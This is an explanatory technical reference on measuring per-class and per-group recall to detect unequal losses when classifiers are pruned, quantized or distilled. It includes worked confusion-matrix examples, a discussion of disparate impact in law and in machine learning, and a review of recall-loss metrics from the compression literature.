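# Per-class recall as a fairness check for compressed classifiers

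## How overall accuracy hides a failing class

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes, such as scans into healthy and diseased, or loan applicants into those likely to repay and those not. Engineers often compress a trained classifier so that it fits on a phone or runs faster. They usually accept the compressed version if its overall accuracy, the share of all test examples it labels correctly, has barely changed. But overall accuracy can barely change even when the classifier stops recognising one class almost entirely. Per-class recall, the share of each class's true members that the classifier labels correctly, reveals this loss. To use it as a fairness check, engineers compare the recall of the compressed and original models on each class to see which people or things the smaller model no longer recognises.

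### Classifiers and the confusion matrix

The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks. A network contains thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives good answers on labelled examples. For a new image, the network computes a score for every class and chooses the class with the highest score. Engineers then evaluate the network on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used in training.

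A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each label the model can give, and each cell counts the items with that combination. Here is one for a hypothetical classifier with three classes and 10,000 test items, of which 9,000 belong to class A, 900 to B and 100 to C.

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,730 | 200 | 70 | 9,000 |
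| B | 80 | 810 | 10 | 900 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 8,825 | 1,015 | 160 | 10,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Four measures come out of the table.

The **recall** of a class is the share of test examples in that class that the model labels correctly. It can be read along a row of the table. The model finds 80 of the 100 C items, so recall is 80% for C, compared with 90% for B and 97% for A. Doctors call the same quantity sensitivity when the class is a disease. Some papers call it class accuracy, including *Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020), which analyzes more than 100,000 compressed image classifiers.

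The **precision** of a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. It is calculated from the class's column. The model labels 160 examples as C, and 80 of them are C, so the precision of C is 50%.

**Overall accuracy** is the sum of the confusion matrix's diagonal divided by the number of test examples, here 9,620 out of 10,000, or 96.2%. Papers on image classification often call it top-1 accuracy to distinguish it from top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest scores.

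**Balanced accuracy** is the plain average of the class recalls, so every class counts equally regardless of its size. Here it is (97 + 90 + 80) / 3 = 89.0%.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Smaller networks need less memory and energy and respond sooner. There are three common ways to get one.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, so they add nothing to the calculation and the software can skip them. The most common rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Training usually continues afterwards so that the remaining weights can compensate. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains. Pruning often happens in rounds. Paganini removed 20% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds, which leaves a little over 1% of the original weights (0.8²⁰). Unstructured pruning removes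 individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole units, which makes it easier to gain speed on ordinary chips.

Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them less exactly. Networks usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so the software spaces 256 values evenly across the weights' range and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights run from −1 to 1, these values are about 0.008 apart, and no weight changes by more than about 0.004. The weights take up a quarter of the original space. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), which prompted much of the later work, quantized finished networks in three ways. The first used 16-bit numbers. The second stored the weights as 8-bit integers but calculated the range of the intermediate results while the model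 ran. The third used integers throughout, which requires a small sample of representative data to set those ranges in advance.

Distillation trains a second, smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small network learns from the large one's full set of scores as well as the right answers. Scores of 70% for rock crab and 25% for fiddler crab, for example, indicate which classes resemble each other, information that a label alone lacks. The result is a new network rather than an altered copy, so it can inherit the large one's errors and add its own.

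Every compression method shifts the classifier's scores. An example's predicted label changes when the shift is larger than the gap between the top class and the runner-up, so examples with narrow gaps change first. These examples may not be spread evenly across the classes.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

The reason that overall accuracy can miss a failing class is a piece of arithmetic. Write N for the number of test examples, nᵢ for the number truly in class i, and hᵢ for the number of those that the model labels correctly. The class makes up a share pᵢ = nᵢ / N of the test set, and its recall is rᵢ = hᵢ / nᵢ. Every correct answer belongs to exactly one true class, so adding up the correct answers class by class gives

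accuracy = Σ hᵢ / N = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (hᵢ / nᵢ) = Σ pᵢ × rᵢ

Overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by class size. This holds exactly for any model. It also holds for other non-overlapping groups that make up the test set, such as age bands, with each group's accuracy replacing class recall.

Now compress the model and run it on the same test set. The shares stay as they were, and so

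change in accuracy = Σ pᵢ × (change in rᵢ)

When a class loses all of its recall, overall accuracy falls by its share of the test set, pᵢ, times its previous recall, rᵢ, so the drop is never more than pᵢ. Gains in other classes can also offset the loss, because each class's change in recall is weighted by its size. If a class with 1% of the examples loses 40 points of recall, a class with 90% can offset that by gaining less than half a point.

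Suppose that compression does the following to the three-class model.

| Class | Share of test set | Recall, original | Recall, compressed | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 97.0% | 97.2% | +0.18 |
| B | 9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.00 |
| C | 1% | 80.0% | 40.0% | −0.40 |
| Overall accuracy | | 96.20% | 95.98% | −0.22 |
| Balanced accuracy | | 89.0% | 75.7% | |

Overall accuracy falls by about a fifth of a point, so an engineer who accepts a loss of up to half a point would ship the model. The compressed model gets 18 more A items right and 40 more C items wrong, a net loss of 22 correct answers in 10,000. If C were a rare cancer, the compressed model would miss 60 patients with the disease, up from 20. Balanced accuracy drops by more than 13 points because it gives C a third of the weight instead of a hundredth.

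A failing class is easier to miss when there are more classes. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50 test images for each class, so losing all recall on one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 point. In the experiments by Hooker and colleagues, the original ImageNet models averaged 76.68% accuracy and the models at 50% sparsity averaged 75.87%, a loss of 0.81 point. By this reference's own calculation, the loss would be the same if every class lost 0.81 point of recall or if between ten and eleven classes of average recall went to zero and the rest did not change. The two cases can't be told apart from overall accuracy, but the study's class-level results show that pruned models do lose recall unevenly.

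Balanced accuracy does not help on ImageNet, where all classes are the same size, so it equals overall accuracy. It corrects for unequal class sizes, which is why it showed the loss in the three-class example, but with 1,000 classes, each class contributes only a thousandth of the average. Finding a failing class requires checking the recalls individually, or at least the lowest ones.

The identity also shows that a limit on accuracy loss is a weak safeguard. If the limit is d points and a class makes up a share p of the examples, that class can lose d / p points of recall without breaching the limit, even if no other class improves. With a limit of half a point, a class with 1% of the examples can lose 50 points of recall, and a class with 0.5% or less can lose all of its recall. Paganini observed in 2020 that developers of compressed models usually set thresholds for acceptable performance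 loss, and criticised the habit of judging new pruning methods only by total accuracy and computing cost. One of Paganini's case studies imitates a production rule that requires a classifier of handwritten digits to keep at least 98% accuracy. The ten digits are roughly equally frequent, so by this reference's own calculation, a model could meet the rule with perfect recall on nine digits and only about 80% on the tenth.

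The weights are a further problem because they are the class shares of the test set, which may be quite different from those where the model is used. In a clinic where 80% of cases are A, 10% are B and 10% are C, the original model would have an accuracy of 94.6% and the compressed model 90.8%, assuming that the recalls carry over. Although neither model has changed, the loss in accuracy grows from a fifth of a point on the test set to nearly four points in the clinic.

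### Why recall needs precision beside it

Recall can also mislead, because a model can raise its recall on a class just by assigning that label more often. A model that labeled every item C would have 100% recall on C, but its precision on C would be 1% and its recall on A and B would be zero.

Milder versions of this are easy to produce by accident, particularly when someone is trying to repair a compressed model. The confusion matrix of the compressed model might look like this:

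| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,748 | 222 | 30 | 9,000 |
| B | 85 | 810 | 5 | 900 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 8,883 | 1,042 | 75 | 10,000 |

The compressed model predicts C only 75 times, compared with 160 for the original, and 40 of those 75 predictions are correct. Its precision on C is 53%, up from 50%, so a check of precision alone would show a small improvement in the class that compression damaged most.

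Suppose an engineer notices the lost recall and adds a fixed bonus to the score for C, so that C wins more often. The bonus brings the recall of C back to 80%, but the classifier now also mislabels many other items as C, say 390 from A and 41 from B.

| Model | Recall A | Recall B | Recall C | Precision C | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 96.20% | 89.0% |
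| Compressed | 97.2% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 95.98% | 75.7% |
| Compressed, with a bonus for C | 93.2% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 15.7% | 92.42% | 86.4% |

The repair fully restores recall on class C and nearly restores balanced accuracy, which is 86.4% against the original 89.0%. But roughly five out of every six C labels the repaired model assigns are wrong. If a C label leads to a biopsy, the repaired model would result in 431 unnecessary biopsies, compared with 80 for the original.

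Each test item gets exactly one label, so a model that labels more items C must use other labels less. Recall on C rises if some of the added C labels go to C items the model used to miss, and recall on A or B falls if others go to items from those classes that it used to get right. Precision on C falls if the added labels are correct less often than the old ones were. The column totals count how often the model uses each label, so they are a quick first check. If recall on a class rose while the model's use of its label tripled, the model has probably not become any better at recognising that class.

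The check uses recall rather than precision for two reasons. First, recall is the fraction of a class's true members that the model finds, which is what a fairness check is meant to measure. Second, precision depends on the class shares. In the clinic where 10% of cases are C, the original model's precision on C would be about 92%, compared with 50% on the test set, even though the model treats each case the same way. Recall doesn't change with the class shares as long as the members of each class look the same as before, so it is more likely than precision to carry over from the test set to the place of use.

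### "Disparate impact" in law and in machine learning

Papers on compression often call an unequal loss across classes or groups a "disparate impact". The phrase comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court stopped an employer from requiring a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, because both requirements fell harder on Black applicants and employees and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intent did not make the requirements lawful. Under guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If an employer hires 60% of the men who apply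 and 45% of the women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, but the federal government has turned against it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued on 9 June, finds the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. It reads the statute as covering only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Justice Department presented the opinion as a step in carrying out Executive Order 14281, which rejects much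 of disparate-impact liability. The opinion does not change the statute, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

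"Disparate impact" means something different in model compression, so the legal test does not determine whether compressing a model has a disparate impact. The legal test compares groups of people with each other under a single hiring practice, while the compression test compares each group's accuracy before and after compression to see whether some groups lost more than others. These groups need not be people. Hooker and colleagues use the term for ImageNet classes. The machine-learning term also does not include the rest of the legal procedure, in which an employer may defend a practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker may answer that an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

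Selection rate also differs from recall because it counts everyone the model picks, qualified or not. For example, a screening model might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, when 50 of the women are qualified. If the 45 women include 40 of the qualified ones, recall for women is 80%. After compression, the model still selects 50 men and 45 women, so the ratio of selection rates stays at 0.9, but only 25 of the selected women are qualified and their recall drops to 50%.

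## Choosing which classes and groups to measure

Per-class recall shows which classes a model recognizes less well after compression, but a class may not be a group of people. Papers on compression often fail to distinguish three situations that need different measurements: the class is itself a group of people, the class is an outcome that matters to people, or a personal attribute such as sex varies within classes.

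### Classes of people, outcomes, and groups within a class

When a model predicts ethnicity from a photograph, its classes are groups of people, so comparing recall across classes already compares groups. The same is true of the gender classifiers that companies have sold as face-analysis software.

Elsewhere the class is an outcome, such as a disease or a type of cyberattack. Low recall on a disease means that the model misses people who have it, whatever group they belong to. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) pruned networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays and found that performance generally fell sooner and further on rare diseases than on common ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found the same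 pattern with four pruning methods, on chest X-rays and on images of skin lesions. The rarest class in their X-ray training set, pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the middle of the chest), had 88 images, while 44,625 images showed no disease.

Both studies report average precision instead of recall. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so the model scores each disease separately, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a disease counts as present. Average precision does not require this choice because it averages a class's precision over all the cut-offs, weighting each by the recall it adds. But a clinic uses one cut-off, and a fall in average precision does not show how many more patients the model would miss at that cut-off. Anyone who applies the check to a disease classifier should fix the clinic's cut-off first and compute recall there.

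When people in different classes share a personal attribute, neither class recall nor group accuracy is enough. Suppose a model sorts 2,000 people into healthy and ill, and compression halves its recall on ill people in group X and changes nothing else.

| Group | Healthy people | Patients | Recall on patients, original | Recall on patients, compressed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, compressed |
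|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 950 | 50 | 80% | 40% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| Y | 500 | 500 | 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Both | 1,450 | 550 | 89.1% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 93.8% |

Recall on the class "ill" drops by less than four points, because only one patient in eleven belongs to group X. Accuracy for group X drops by two points, because most of its members are healthy, and it remains higher than the accuracy for group Y. The loss of 40 points appears only in the recall for group X within the class "ill". The arithmetic is that of overall accuracy one level down:

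recall of a class = Σ (group's share of the class) × (recall for that group within the class)

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of its training images and blond women 14%. The uncompressed model made fewer errors on men than on women, but it labelled most blond men as not blond.

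Even when the classes are groups of people, they may need splitting into smaller groups. The Gender Shades study of 2018 tested three commercial gender classifiers. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the classifiers had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Recall on the class "woman" would have hidden this difference because it averages over all women.

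### When low recall is a fairness matter

Low recall on a class becomes a fairness problem when the missed examples harm some people more than others. A pruned network that confuses rock crabs with fiddler crabs in holiday photographs just has an engineering fault. A classifier of network traffic that no longer recognises a rare type of attack has a security fault that affects all its users, unless that attack is aimed mainly at one kind of user. Patients with a rare disease are a harder case, since they may have nothing else in common. It is still reasonable to call the result unfair if they alone get more missed diagnoses so that everyone else can have a faster model.

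Object classes can also hide differences between groups of people. Barocas and colleagues describe a test of six object-recognition systems on photographs of household objects from fifty countries. All six were substantially less accurate on images from poorer countries and households. If compression lowers recall on a class of household objects, the engineer should find out whose objects the model now misses before treating the loss as a technical fault.

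Unequal recall does not prove that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently across groups when the groups themselves differ. Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups, but one group's patients come to the clinic earlier, with fainter signs. The best possible model will miss more of that group's patients. If instead the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and its signs look the same in both, any model that does not use group membership should have equal recall for both groups, so a gap would be a reason for suspicion.

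Comparing recall before and after compression avoids part of this difficulty. The original and compressed models are tested on the same patients, so differences between the groups cannot by themselves change recall. Compression may still lower recall most for faint cases, and the group with more of them then has a real loss. But the comparison cannot correct a test set that leaves people out. If one group's milder cases never reach the hospital that supplied the scans, both models' recalls are measured on the wrong population. Pfohl and colleagues warn that results from such data may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how people came to be included.

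Pfohl and colleagues also propose a controlled comparison. The analyst picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as severity, and reweights the whole population until its mix of severity matches the group's. The analyst then subtracts the model's performance on the reweighted population from its performance on the group. A difference near zero means that severity explains the gap. However, they note that a poorly fitted model can pass this test however bad it is, and the same is true of a compressed model. If pruning made a network fail on all faint cases, severity would fully explain the resulting gap between the groups, even though pruning caused the failure. The comparison therefore helps to interpret a gap in the original model, but it does not excuse a loss that appeared with compression.

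### Picking the groups

Barocas and colleagues list race, gender, age, facial hair, hairstyle, glasses, expression, pose and skin tone among the factors that affect systems that analyse faces. Race and gender matter because poor performance can compound existing injustice, but they are hard to record. An official document may give a gender the person does not identify with, and guessing from a photograph risks error and imposes a label. Glasses and hairstyle are easier to record and may be closer to what the network lost in compression, but a recall gap between people with and without glasses reveals little about gaps by race or gender.

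Measuring combinations of attributes as well as single ones soon leaves few examples in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. With ten classes, there are 400 recalls to compute, and a test set of 10,000 examples has an average of only 25 for each, too few for a stable estimate. Existing datasets often have the fewest examples of the groups that most need measuring. Gender Shades reports that women with darker skin appear in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two face datasets. It therefore introduces a new dataset, built from the parliamentary websites of three African and three European countries.

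Engineers can cope by separating exploratory from confirmatory evaluation, a distinction Barocas and colleagues draw. They can scan many classes and combinations for suspicious drops in recall, then choose a few groups before testing those on fresh data with enough examples of each. The fresh data should cover the conditions in which the classifier will be used. For example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss that gap.

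### Equal groups and unequal individuals

Group measurements can miss people whom compression harms, even when the groups are well chosen. Paganini demonstrated this in 2020 with QMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. Two of its three groups of writers are employees of NIST, the US standards agency, and the third is high-school students. Paganini trained a LeNet, a small, early image network, and pruned it over 20 rounds to about 98.6% sparsity, leaving roughly 800 weights. Average accuracy over six repeated experiments fell from about 97% to about 78%.

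The three groups declined by similar amounts, so a check of group averages would have found no disparate impact, but accuracy on writer 469's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%. Slant seems to be part of the explanation. The pruned network did worse on writers whose digits leaned further from the vertical, while slant had little effect on the original network's accuracy. Paganini fitted straight lines to accuracy against slant. By this reference's calculation from the line for one of the employee groups, a writer whose digits lean by about 11 degrees would score half a point below a writer of upright digits before pruning, and about six points below afterwards.

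The case shows that groups can have equal average losses even when losses within them are very unequal. If a dataset records which person each example came from, an engineer can compute the change in accuracy for every person and look at the worst-hit few per cent as well as the group means. In this dataset, looking at those people would have led the engineer to slant, an attribute that few would have thought to list in advance. The case does not show a hidden failure in a model that otherwise looks sound, because no engineer would ship a model that had lost 19 points of accuracy. The figures for single writers also come from one seed, with 34 to 134 digits per writer, and the worst-hit writers might be different in another training run.

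### Finding affected examples without group labels

Most datasets record neither the person nor the group. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues devised a method that needs no such labels, because it finds individual images on which compression changes the prediction. They trained 30 original networks from different seeds and 30 pruned networks at each level of sparsity. They flagged a test image as a "pruning-identified exemplar" if the label that the original networks predicted most often differed from the one that the pruned networks predicted most often. The method doesn't use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled data.

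At 90% sparsity, the method flagged 10.27% of the ImageNet test images, 2.16% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 16.17% of the celebrity photographs. The flagged images were difficult even before pruning. An original ImageNet network labelled 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set.

To learn what the flagged images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images, a balanced mix of flagged and other images. The volunteers did not know which were which.

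| Property of the image | Flagged images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects, more than one label reasonable | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a painting or cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

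The largest difference is in fine distinctions, such as bassinet against cradle. Corrupted images were no more common among the flagged ones.

The method treats every flip alike. Suppose that 16 of the 30 original networks call a photograph blond and 14 of the compressed ones do. The majority changes and the method flags the image, although only two votes have moved. If all 30 originals say blond and only 16 compressed networks do, 14 votes have moved, and the method misses the image. The 2020 study by Hooker and colleagues, which turned to fairness across sex and age and renamed the flagged images "compression-identified exemplars", added a score that corrects this. For each label i, let bᵢ be the number of original networks that choose it and vᵢ the number of compressed ones. The taxicab distance is

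d = Σ |bᵢ − vᵢ|

The distance is 4 for the first photograph and 28 for the second, out of a possible 60. An auditor can rank the test set by this distance and inspect as many images as time allows. In the celebrity dataset at 90% sparsity, accuracy was 94.07% on all images, 62.35% on the top tenth of the ranking and 50.10% on the top hundredth.

Attributes that were rare in the training data were overrepresented among the top-ranked images. The method could therefore help check fairness, since a reviewer who looks through the ranking may notice that many of the faces are, say, of older men. The reviewer also needs to look at a random sample of unranked images to tell whether older men are more common in the ranking than in the dataset.

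An image is flagged when compression changes the answer, whether or not the change does harm. With only two classes, every change makes a correct majority answer wrong or a wrong one correct. Pruning to 90% flagged 3,229 celebrity photographs but lowered average accuracy by only 0.66 points, or about 130 images by this reference's own calculation, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. To find harm, the auditor has to check the answers against the true labels and count the newly wrong and newly correct ones separately for each class and group.

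### Comparing originals with originals

Retraining a classifier can change its prediction for some images, even without compression. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same ImageNet network repeatedly and found that two copies, each about 76% accurate, disagreed on 15.22% of the test images. The disagreement was 5.87% on correctly classified images and 44.77% on misclassified ones. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports a similar effect on nine chemistry datasets, where retraining on resampled data changed between 8.0% and 21.8% of predictions while accuracy moved by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

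Taking the majority label from 30 networks removes much of this noise, but not for borderline images. If each original network has a 60% chance of labelling an image "cradle" and otherwise labels it "bassinet", and ties are settled by a coin toss, two separate sets of 30 original networks would give different majority labels about 24% of the time, by this reference's own calculation. If the chance were 50%, they would differ half the time.

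Hooker and colleagues (2019) did not report a comparison of the original models with each other, but their ImageNet counts give some indication of what it would have shown. The shares below are this report's own calculations.

| Compression | Accuracy | Images flagged | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 2,019 | 4.0% |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46% | 2,093 | 4.2% |
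| 8-bit weights, ranges set while running | 76.10% | 2,193 | 4.4% |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 1,819 | 3.6% |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 2,193 | 4.4% |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 3,073 | 6.1% |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 5,136 | 10.3% |

Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers barely alters a network, yet 4% of the images were flagged for this method. The study describes training a separate population of networks for each compression method, so most of those flags probably come from the different seeds. If 4% is roughly the noise level, noise could account for almost all the flags at 30% and 50% sparsity and with both 8-bit methods, and for a large part of those at 90% sparsity. The human study has the same weakness. Any two sets of networks are likely to disagree on images with several objects or fine distinctions, so the volunteers may have been describing borderline images in general and not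 the ones that pruning damages.

Training a second set of original networks from new seeds and flagging the images on which the two original sets disagree gives a noise rate for each class and group. Suppose comparing the compressed networks with the originals flags 12% of the images of older women. If the two original sets disagree on 11%, compression has probably had little effect on that group. If they disagree on only 4%, compression has probably had a larger effect than noise alone would explain.

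Few engineers can train so many networks, but even one extra original is useful. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) compared a pruned network with its parent (the network it was pruned from) and with a separately trained original. One test took the 10% of an image's pixels that mattered most to one network and measured how well another could classify the image from those pixels alone. Over a range of pruning levels, the pruned network behaved more like its parent than the separately trained one did. An engineer can make the same comparison on predicted labels. If the pruned network disagrees with its parent more often than a second original does, pruning has changed more predictions than retraining would. A lower rate is reassuring only if the disagreements are not concentrated in one class or group.

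### Wrong labels as false alarms

Errors in the test labels can make a class look harmed when the model has not become worse. Suppose a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle and is labelled "paddle". If the original network predicts "paddle" and the compressed one predicts "canoe", measured recall for the paddle class falls, although both predictions are reasonable. Five such photographs among the 50 in an ImageNet class would lower its recall by ten percentage points. This false alarm arises only when the doubtful label matches the original network's prediction but not the compressed one's. If neither model's prediction matches a wrong label, both recalls fall equally and the difference between them in percentage points stays the same.

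It makes sense to look for label errors among flagged images, since a fifth of those in the ImageNet study had wrong or inadequate labels. The evidence from medicine is weaker. Holste and colleagues adapted the method to X-rays that can show several diseases. They averaged the scores of 30 original and 30 pruned networks separately, ranked the diseases on each image by each average, and flagged the 5% of images where the two rankings agreed least. The five rarest diseases appeared 3 to 15 times more often among the flagged images than among the rest. Six radiologists then reviewed 240 X-rays, half of them flagged. They fully agreed with the label on 55% of the flagged images and 57.5% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doubtful labels were therefore common in both groups.

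Before treating a drop in recall as harm, an engineer should have reviewers recheck the labels of the affected class without seeing either model's answers. The reviewers should check images where the models agree as well as those where they differ, because correcting only the disputed labels would bias the comparison. The engineer can then recompute both recalls with the corrected labels and see how much of the drop remains.

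## Measuring how much each class lost

Each class has two recalls, one from the original model and one from the compressed model. There are many ways to calculate a loss from these pairs, and they can disagree about which class lost more. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. In a test set with two classes of equal size, X and Y, pruning lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 60%, recall on X from 90% to 70%, and recall on Y from 70% to 50%. By some measures the two classes lost equally, by others Y lost more, and by others X did.

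In the formulas below, r is a class's recall and A is overall accuracy in the original model, while r′ and A′ are the same quantities in the compressed model.

### Drops, lowest recalls and gaps

The recall drop shows how many more members of a class the model now misses:

recall drop = r − r′

Recall drops by 20 points for both X and Y, so the compressed model misses 20 more out of every 100 people or objects in each class. The drop alone does not show what a class's recall was before or after compression.

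Worst-class recall shows how well the model does on the class it recognises least:

worst-class recall = the smallest r′ of any class

Worst-class recall here falls from 70% to 50%. With two classes, guessing by coin toss would also identify half the members of Y, and Good and colleagues describe the pruned network's predictions for that class as no better than a guess. Worst-class recall does not reflect losses in any class that is not the worst. If a third class had fallen from 95% to 60%, worst-class recall would still be 50%.

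The max-min gap shows how far apart the best and worst classes are:

max-min gap = largest r′ − smallest r′

In *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression*, Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) define the gap using error rates instead of recall. A class's error rate is the share of its members that the model gets wrong, or 1 − r, so the gap is the same. They warn that the gap can depend too much on outlier classes. On ImageNet, for example, two of the 1,000 classes determine it. They therefore also look at the distribution of drops across all classes.

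A change in the gap is also hard to interpret on its own. If X had fallen to 50% along with Y, the gap would have closed, but X would have been worse off and Y no better. The gap can widen even when no group loses recall. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a distilled classifier of census records had higher recall than its teacher for every racial group. But the equalized-odds difference, which covers gaps between groups in both recall and false alarms, rose from 0.431 to 0.490.

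### Recall compared with accuracy

If overall accuracy falls, most classes will lose some recall, and the next question is whether a given class lost more than the rest. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues framed this as a ratio:

recall relative to accuracy = r / A

If compression affects every class in proportion, this ratio stays the same for each. For Y it falls from 0.875 to 0.833, so Y lost more than its proportional share.

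Good and colleagues subtract instead. Their recall balance shows how many points a class is above or below overall accuracy:

recall balance = r − A

It is +10 points for X and −10 for Y, both before and after pruning. They then divide by accuracy to express the distance as a fraction of the model's overall performance:

normalised recall balance = (r − A) / A

The normalised balance grows from 1/8 to 1/6 in size for both classes. It gives the same information as the ratio used by Hooker and colleagues, because r / A equals 1 plus the normalised balance. Good and colleagues give a different relation, apparently by mistake. They divide by accuracy rather than by the class's own recall because dividing by a very low recall would produce extreme values, and the result would be undefined for a class with zero recall.

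The choice between ratio and difference affects how to read the results of the 2019 study. Hooker and colleagues state their null hypothesis, that compression affects a class no differently from the whole, as an unchanged ratio r / A. But they ran Welch's t-test on the difference r − A, comparing the compressed and original networks. In the two-class example, the hypothesis as written is false because the ratios change, yet a test on the differences would find nothing. Conversely, if recall had fallen to 67.5% on X and 52.5% on Y, both ratios would be unchanged, but the differences would have shrunk from 10 points to 7.5.

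The two versions diverge most for classes far from average accuracy in heavily compressed models. For an ImageNet class with a recall of 40% in the original network, an unchanged ratio would mean a recall of 39.6% at 50% sparsity, and an unchanged difference would mean 39.2%. At 90% sparsity the figures are 37.9% and 35.9%, a gap of about one image out of the class's 50. These figures are this reference's own calculations from the published accuracies. The study's counts of affected classes are therefore the numbers of classes whose distance from overall accuracy changed in percentage points.

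### The intensification ratio and its slope

To find out whether pruning pushes classes further from the average, Good and colleagues compare the normalised balance after pruning with the one before:

intensification ratio = [(r′ − A′) / A′] / [(r − A) / A]

A value above 1 means that a class that was below average has fallen relatively further below it, or that a class above average has moved relatively further above. In the example, the ratio is (1/6) / (1/8) = 4/3 for both classes. The formula can also be written as

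intensification ratio = [(r′ − A′) / (r − A)] × (A / A′)

Here the first factor is 1, because both classes are still ten points from the average. The whole increase comes from the second factor, 80/60, which reflects the fall in accuracy. Good and colleagues anticipate the objection that falling accuracy alone might produce ratios above 1. They answer that random pruning, which also lowers accuracy, did not do so in their experiments. So a fall in accuracy does not guarantee a high ratio, but it can account for all of one, as it does here.

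The intensification ratio is unstable for classes whose recall starts close to overall accuracy, because its denominator is then almost zero. In one pruned network, a class had 90.3% recall before pruning, when overall accuracy was 90.26%, and its ratio was −64. In another, a class started with the same recall, but overall accuracy was 90.33%, and the class's ratio was 30. Each class had 1,000 test images, so one more wrong answer in the first class before pruning, or one more right answer in the second, would have reversed the sign of its ratio.

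Good and colleagues therefore summarise a whole model by a slope, α. They plot each class's normalised balance after pruning against the one before, and fit a straight line through the origin. With b for a class's normalised balance before pruning and b′ for the one after,

α = Σ (b × b′) / Σ b²

α is an average of the intensification ratios, weighted by b², so classes that started near the average have little effect on it. Over the 30 networks that included the two extreme cases, the plain average of the ratios ranged from −5.0 to 4.5, while α ranged only from 1.3 to 1.7.

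Because of the weighting, α is a poor check on individual classes. Suppose three equally large classes have recalls of 90%, 80% and 70%, and compression lowers the second to 50% without changing the others. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and α is 8/7, or about 1.14. That is lower than the 4/3 in the two-class example, where both classes lost the same number of points. The second class has no weight in α because its recall started exactly at the average.

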